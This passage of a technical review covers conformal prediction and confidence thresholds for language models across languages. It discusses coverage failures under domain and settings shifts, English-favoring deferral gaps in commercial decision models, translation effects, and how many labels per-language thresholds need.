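The method also needs the two sources to overlap. Suppose the 99 English examples have a total weight of 85 and the new question has a weight of 15. The English examples then make up only 85% of the total weight, so no cut-off can reach 90% and the set must contain every answer. With English and Khmer, the classifier could separate the sources perfectly by their script. All the English examples would then have a weight of zero, and every set would be valid but uninformative because it would contain every answer.

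Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to avoid such extreme weights in two ways. They estimate the weights from each question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They also replace each new question's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration example, so that the same cut-off applies to the whole batch of new questions.

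They tested 16 models on English multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another in all 272 combinations. With every model, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% for some combinations, and with several models it did so for more than half. The new method raised the median set coverage for every model and helped most where the ordinary method had failed worst, but it made the sets moderately larger.

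The second change would be risky for a new language because it removes a warning sign. If all the English examples are equally unlike the Khmer questions, they all get the same tiny weight. The substitute weight is then equally tiny, so the common factor cancels and the method gives the ordinary English cut-off. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, only uneven weights make the method more conservative, although they write that uniformly low weights do.

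The guarantee is 90% coverage minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the score distributions of the old and new data. Calculating the penalty requires labels from the new source, which are missing.

### Weighting by nearest neighbours

Free text needs a different approach, because each word depends on the ones before it. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, calibrate the model again for each token. They store the model's hidden states for a collection of reference texts, along with the score of the correct next token in each case. When the model is about to produce a token, the method looks up the 100 stored states closest to the current one and weights them by

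w = exp(−d² / τ)

where d is the distance and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. It then computes a cut-off from their scores and returns a set of possible next tokens.

Set coverage should be at least

1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢεᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i as a share of the total, including a weight of 1 for the new input, and εᵢ measures how different its source is from that of the new input. As with Lin and colleagues' penalty, the last term is practically impossible to estimate. The original proof also assumed weights fixed in advance, whereas these depend on the data.

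In translation from German and Japanese into English, the prediction sets' coverage ranged from 82.5% to 91.3%, against a target of 90%. The sets contained 16 to 38% of the vocabulary on average, or thousands of possible next tokens. An earlier conformal method covered more than 99% of the correct tokens, but only by including at least 94% of the vocabulary.

Ulmer and colleagues simulated unfamiliar input by adding random noise to the model's internal numbers. When the model continued English text, the prediction sets grew with the noise and their coverage stayed close to the target. They did not test a language missing from the stored examples.

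If a Khmer sentence produced hidden states far enough from all the stored ones, the weights of the 100 neighbours would add up to less than 9. No cut-off could then reach 90%, so this method's prediction set would contain the whole vocabulary. But a translation model can mistranslate a Khmer sentence into ordinary English. Its hidden states might then lie close to those from German sentences it translated correctly, and the cut-off would be too strict with no sign of a problem.

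### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Sometimes the calibration data include every group that the system will meet, but not in the right proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability πₖ that an input belongs to each group k. The cut-off is the smallest value q for which

Σₖ πₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

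where nₖ is the number of calibration examples in the group and mₖ(q) is the number with a score of at most q. For a message that could equally well be Hindi or Urdu, a cut-off that covers 97% of one and 83% of the other would do.

The proof requires a perfect classifier, or at least one whose probabilities are right on average within every mixture of groups that may occur. Wang and colleagues drew 100 different mixtures of images from 26 groups and aimed for 90% set coverage. For one network, the standard deviation of coverage across mixtures was 2.6 percentage points with the ordinary method and 0.9 with theirs. Averaging the classifier's estimates over the whole test set reduced the deviation to 0.6.

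Another version needs no group labels and weights examples by similarity, as the nearest-neighbour method does. It was tested on Llama-3-8B's answers to mixtures of English trivia questions and mathematics problems in varying proportions, and was meant to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers. The share it actually flagged varied less between mixtures than with the ordinary method.

None of these guarantees covers a language absent from the calibration data. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over the groups it was trained on, so it might treat a Khmer question as Thai and apply the Thai cut-off. Using the highest cut-off of any known group is more cautious. Wang and colleagues found that this covered every mixture but made the sets much larger than necessary. Even the highest cut-off would still fail in a language harder for the model than all the known ones.

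### A change in the model's settings

The guarantee can also fail when the language and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines temperature and quantization (storing a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory), two settings that companies often change after calibration. Changing either one changes the probabilities, and therefore the scores, so the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable.

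An unplanned change in temperature makes an existing cut-off wrong. Suppose the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.10, and a question has two answers with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The set then contains both. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, so the second answer drops out even if it is correct.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to 7 billion parameters on four English datasets, using three levels of quantization and four temperatures. They varied these settings for calibration but always tested the models at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, set coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings as testing, 63.9% with the other 11 combinations, and 50.8% with the worst combination for each model. On common-sense questions, the average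 fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%. When the task was sorting encyclopedia entries, coverage fell to about 80% for some models but ended up above the target for others.

They conclude that changing either setting alone is enough to cause the problem. Their figures suggest that temperature matters more, but don't isolate the effect of quantization. Nine of the 11 mismatched combinations on MMLU-Pro differed in temperature, and the average hardly changed when they also varied the quantization of the model in use.

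A developer with access to the logits can avoid the temperature problem by always computing the scores at the temperature used for calibration. If the settings aren't known in advance, the developer can use the highest cut-off from all the likely combinations, which restores the guarantee for each of them but makes the prediction sets larger. When the new settings are known, recalibration takes little work even in Khmer, because the labels stay valid and the developer only has to rerun the model on the same questions.

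Users of hosted models may not know that anything has changed. When Yao and colleagues sent the same MASSIVE requests to GPT-6 Luna on two different days, its top answer changed for 5.5% of them.

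## Can one confidence threshold serve every language?

Conformal prediction controls how often a set of answers contains the right one, but many systems act on a single answer when its confidence reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Otherwise they defer, usually by passing the request to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by the handled share, which is the share of requests the system answers itself, and the selective error, which is the error rate among those requests. If a system handles 600 of 1,000 requests and gets 30 of them wrong, its handled share is 60% and its selective error is 5%.

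If a system uses one confidence threshold for all languages, it may let through more wrong answers in some languages, or defer more requests that it would have answered correctly.

### Errors that an English threshold lets through

Du and colleagues measured the first kind of harm in their 25 open decision models. For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the handled English answers were right, then applied that threshold to the same questions in 13 other languages. They also calculated how many of the questions each model could handle if every language had its own threshold for 95% accuracy.

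| Language | Accuracy of handled answers, English threshold (%) | Handled share, own threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 85 |
| German | 93.6 | 80 |
| Thai | 91.8 | 67 |
| Swahili | 90.6 | 62 |
| Tamil | 90.0 | 60 |
| Average of 13 languages | 92.6 | 73 |

With the English threshold, the error rate among handled requests rose from 5% to 10% in Tamil, although the models handled fewer requests there. Separate thresholds fixed the error rate, but the models then had to defer 40% of Tamil requests.

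Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid this trade-off. Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled answers cut the average ECE from 4.1 points to 2.9. But rescaling barely reorders the answers, so reaching 95% accuracy would still mean deferring about as many of them as before.

### Correct answers that the system defers

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues measured the second kind of harm in three commercial decision models: GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Perplexity's Decider. They sent each model 1,000 digital-assistant requests in each of MASSIVE's 51 languages and used a threshold of 0.9. The question and the 59 possible intents were always in English.

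GPT-6 Luna correctly recognized a request for the time in three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore handle only the English request.

For their main measure, Yao and colleagues took the requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, and subtracted the share handled in the other language from the share handled in English. They then averaged this gap over the 50 other languages. They wrote down the sample, models, threshold, measure and test before sending any of these requests. That matters because with 51 languages and many possible measures, researchers can easily find a striking difference by chance.

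| | GPT-6 Luna | Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead among requests correct in both languages (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Handled share in English (%) | 59 | 75 | 78 |
| Handled share in Swahili (%) | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| Lowest handled share (%) | 27 (Javanese) | 33 (Tamil) | 48 (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English (%) | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Highest selective error (%) | 8.1 (Javanese) | 7.0 (Albanian) | 8.2 (Albanian) |

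English was ahead in all 150 comparisons, by 2 to 39 points, and its lead was statistically significant for all three models. This is the study's only confirmatory result. The plan also listed secondary measures, such as the handled share in each language, but set no test of success for them. The results below on common error targets, translation, natively written requests and numbers of labels are exploratory, and Yao and colleagues did not correct for running many such analyses.

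The number of correct answers that a system defers follows from three ordinary figures:

correct but deferred = accuracy − handled share × (1 − selective error)

In English, GPT-6 Luna's correct answers that went to a person made up 78% − 59% × (1 − 5.1%), or 22%, of all requests. In Swahili, they made up 66% − 36% × (1 − 5.8%), or 32%, so nearly half of the model's correct Swahili answers went to a person.

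Selective errors aren't this low on every task. In a smaller test on XNLI's sentence pairs, among the answers GPT-6 Luna gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 11% were wrong in English and 29% were wrong in Urdu.

### Why calibration doesn't reveal the gap

GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.0 in English and within 1.8 points of that in the other languages, with no statistically detectable differences. But the handled share differed by up to 32 points.

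A well-calibrated model should be less confident where it is less accurate, so a single threshold can reject more of its correct answers in one language than in another. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 English answers a confidence of 95% and the other 40 a confidence of 50%. In a second language, only 30 answers get 95% and 70 get 50%. If these confidences match the model's actual accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated in both languages. Yet a threshold of 0.9 accepts 74% of its correct answers in English and only 45% in the second language. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for the second language would accept every answer, but more than a third of them would be wrong.

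The gap therefore doesn't show that the scores are wrong, and a developer may not be able to close it by accepting lower scores. But it means that speakers of some languages get much less automatic service, which calibration results alone wouldn't show.

Lower accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap. For a planned secondary measure, Yao and colleagues recalculated each language's handled share as if 75% of its answers were right, without changing the rates at which the system handled right and wrong answers. English still led the average language by 7 to 9 percentage points.

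### A separate threshold for each language

It is fairer to compare languages at the same permitted error rate than at the same threshold. Yao and colleagues split the 1,000 requests in half, found the lowest threshold for each language that kept selective error within 5% on one half, and applied it to the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

The handled share was higher in English than the average for the other languages by 17.3 points for GPT-6 Luna, 18.0 for Decision-1 and 18.9 for Perplexity Decider. The English error rates of Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider had been below 5% at the old threshold, so their English thresholds could be lowered. This raised their handled shares in English to 81% and 87%, compared with averages of only 63% and 68% for the other languages.

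Some of this lead would remain even if confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A system could then handle a share of requests equal to its accuracy divided by 0.95 before its selective error exceeded 5%. For GPT-6 Luna, that share is 82% in English and averages 78% in the other languages. The same calculation gives a lead of about 8 points for Decision-1 and 6 for Perplexity Decider. Better ranking could therefore remove more than half of the lead, but removing the rest would require more accurate answers in the other languages.

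### Is translated text the cause?

Every non-English request in MASSIVE is a translation from English. Awkward translations might lower a model's confidence, and because the dataset has been public since 2022, the models may have seen the English originals in training. Either could give English an unfair advantage.

Yao and colleagues therefore turned to InjongoIntent, a dataset of requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote themselves. For 622 of these requests, the dataset includes a human English translation. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the models handled the English one 25 to 33 percentage points more often. This is evidence against translated text being the main cause, because here the English versions were the translations.

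Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the gap. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because there were only 31 to 40 requests per language, and translators may have made some requests clearer than the originals. The larger lead also isn't directly comparable with the one on MASSIVE, which has different languages and intents.

English instructions don't seem to be the main cause either. When Yao and colleagues translated the question and the intent descriptions into each user's language, the English lead hardly changed for Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, and it grew from 8 to 18 points for GPT-6 Luna.

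### Translating requests into English

A system can also translate each request into English before classifying it. Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini for all 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests. At a threshold of 0.9, English's lead among requests correct in both languages fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. GPT-6 Luna's handled share rose from 27% to 57% in Javanese and from 36% to 58% in Swahili. After translation, Khmer had the lowest handled share on all three models, at 45–60%.

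Translating a request back into English might restore the original wording, which would make the method look better than it is. This happened for 18% of the requests, but leaving them out barely changed the result. Machine translation also helped with requests written natively in five African languages, raising Decision-1's average handled share from 43% to 81% and its accuracy from 70% to 92%.

Translation narrows English's lead by less when every language has to meet the same 5% error target. Under that target, English's lead after translation was 14 points for GPT-6 Luna, 7 for Decision-1 and 11 for Perplexity Decider. GPT-6 Luna's drop from 17 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

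Mistranslations may explain why translation helps less here. If the translator turns a Khmer request into clear but inaccurate English, the classifier can assign high confidence to the wrong intent. A system that reasons in English has a similar weakness. In Swahili, selective error at the 0.9 threshold rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on GPT-6 Luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity Decider. A developer who adds translation should therefore measure errors again before keeping the old threshold.

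### Deferring to a larger model

Some systems send uncertain requests to a larger model instead of a person. This saves computing power if the small model's confidence shows which of its errors the large model can correct. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (October 2026) tests this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, with small (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and large (3 to 4 billion) versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. It measures confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

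On two of the three tasks, sending the least confident half of the questions to the large model gave better accuracy than sending a random half, by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and 2.5 to 5.6 on sorting texts by topic. On the third task, difficult exam questions, it made no detectable difference for Qwen and Gemma and gained about 1 point for Llama. The average AUROC for using low confidence to detect errors that the large model would correct was only 0.51 on this task. Even among their most confident fifth of answers, the small models were wrong 63 to 86% of the time.

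A good score for deferring to a larger model therefore has to predict whether the larger model will correct the smaller one's error, since deferring a question that both get wrong only uses more compute. Both models were wrong on about two-thirds of the exam questions.

A single ranking for all four languages also gave them unequal access to the large model. When half of all questions went to it, the shares for the most and least favored languages differed by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. English had the smallest share in five of the nine task-model combinations, because high confidence left its questions with the weaker model.

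Sending the least confident half of the questions in each language removes this difference without labels. Average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably in seven of the nine combinations. But equal quotas don't control the error rate, and gaps in accuracy between languages remained.

### How many labels does a threshold need?

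A few hundred labels per language bring accuracy close to the target on average. When Du and colleagues fitted thresholds for 95% accuracy, the handled answers in other languages were 93.7% accurate with 50 labels per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

A particular threshold can miss the target even when the average is close to it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, thresholds fitted to a 5% error limit had error rates above it on new requests about half the time, even with 500 labels. The fitting chooses the lowest threshold that passes, so the error rate on the labelled requests is close to the limit, and the rate on new requests can fall on either side by chance. With more labels, thresholds typically exceed the limit by less, but almost as often.

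To be more certain, a developer can require statistical evidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. Yao and colleagues used a procedure that starts at a threshold of 0.99 and tests lower and lower ones until one fails. The last threshold to pass meets the limit with at least 90% confidence, as long as future requests resemble the labelled ones. If 0.99 fails, the system defers every request. The table shows the percentage of combinations of language and random sample for which the procedure approved a threshold.

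| Labelled requests per language | GPT-6 Luna | Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 150 | 2 | 30 | 27 |
| 300 | 11 | 63 | 55 |
| 500 | 18 | 87 | 78 |

Only requests above the threshold count as evidence. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 45 handled requests would be 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. To pass, a threshold therefore needs at least 45 handled requests with no errors, or 77 with one. If only a tenth of a language's requests reach a confidence of 0.99, collecting 45 of them requires labeling about 450 requests. GPT-6 Luna gives such high probabilities less often, so it rarely passes the first test.

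The procedure also favors English. With 500 labels, it approved a threshold for Perplexity Decider in every English sample but in only 12% of Khmer samples. When samples without an approved threshold are counted as zero, the system handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages.

About 200 labels per language are therefore a reasonable minimum for a threshold that only has to be right on average. A developer who needs to be confident in the threshold for each language should plan for 300 to 500, and more for models or languages with few high scores.

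A threshold is also specific to one confidence score, because answers with a token probability of 0.9 can have a quite different error rate from answers with a stated confidence of 90%. Alfarano and colleagues found that the best score depends on the model's size, so a developer who moves to a larger model may need a different score and then a new threshold.

### What to report for each language

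Yao and colleagues recommend reporting each language's calibration, the share of its requests handled at the threshold in use, and the gap in that share between it and a reference language on requests answered correctly in both. Measuring the share handled requires no labels, so a developer can track it continuously on real requests.

The same report should include selective error, the share of handled requests that the model answers wrongly, because this can differ between languages even when the model handles the same share of requests in each. A small open model that Yao and colleagues tested on XNLI handled 71 to 83% of requests in every language, but up to 34% of its handled answers were wrong. An older classifier trained on MASSIVE requests in all 51 languages reduced the English lead to 1.8 points, but its selective error reached 14% in Khmer.

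Du and colleagues advise checking thresholds on text that people wrote or translated, rather than on a language model's translations. Hosted models also need repeated checks, since 6% of GPT-6 Luna's decisions to handle or defer a request changed when it received the same requests on a different day.

The report should also give the number of labelled requests used to calculate each error rate. GPT-6 Luna got 22 of 272 handled Javanese requests wrong, an error rate of 8.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.
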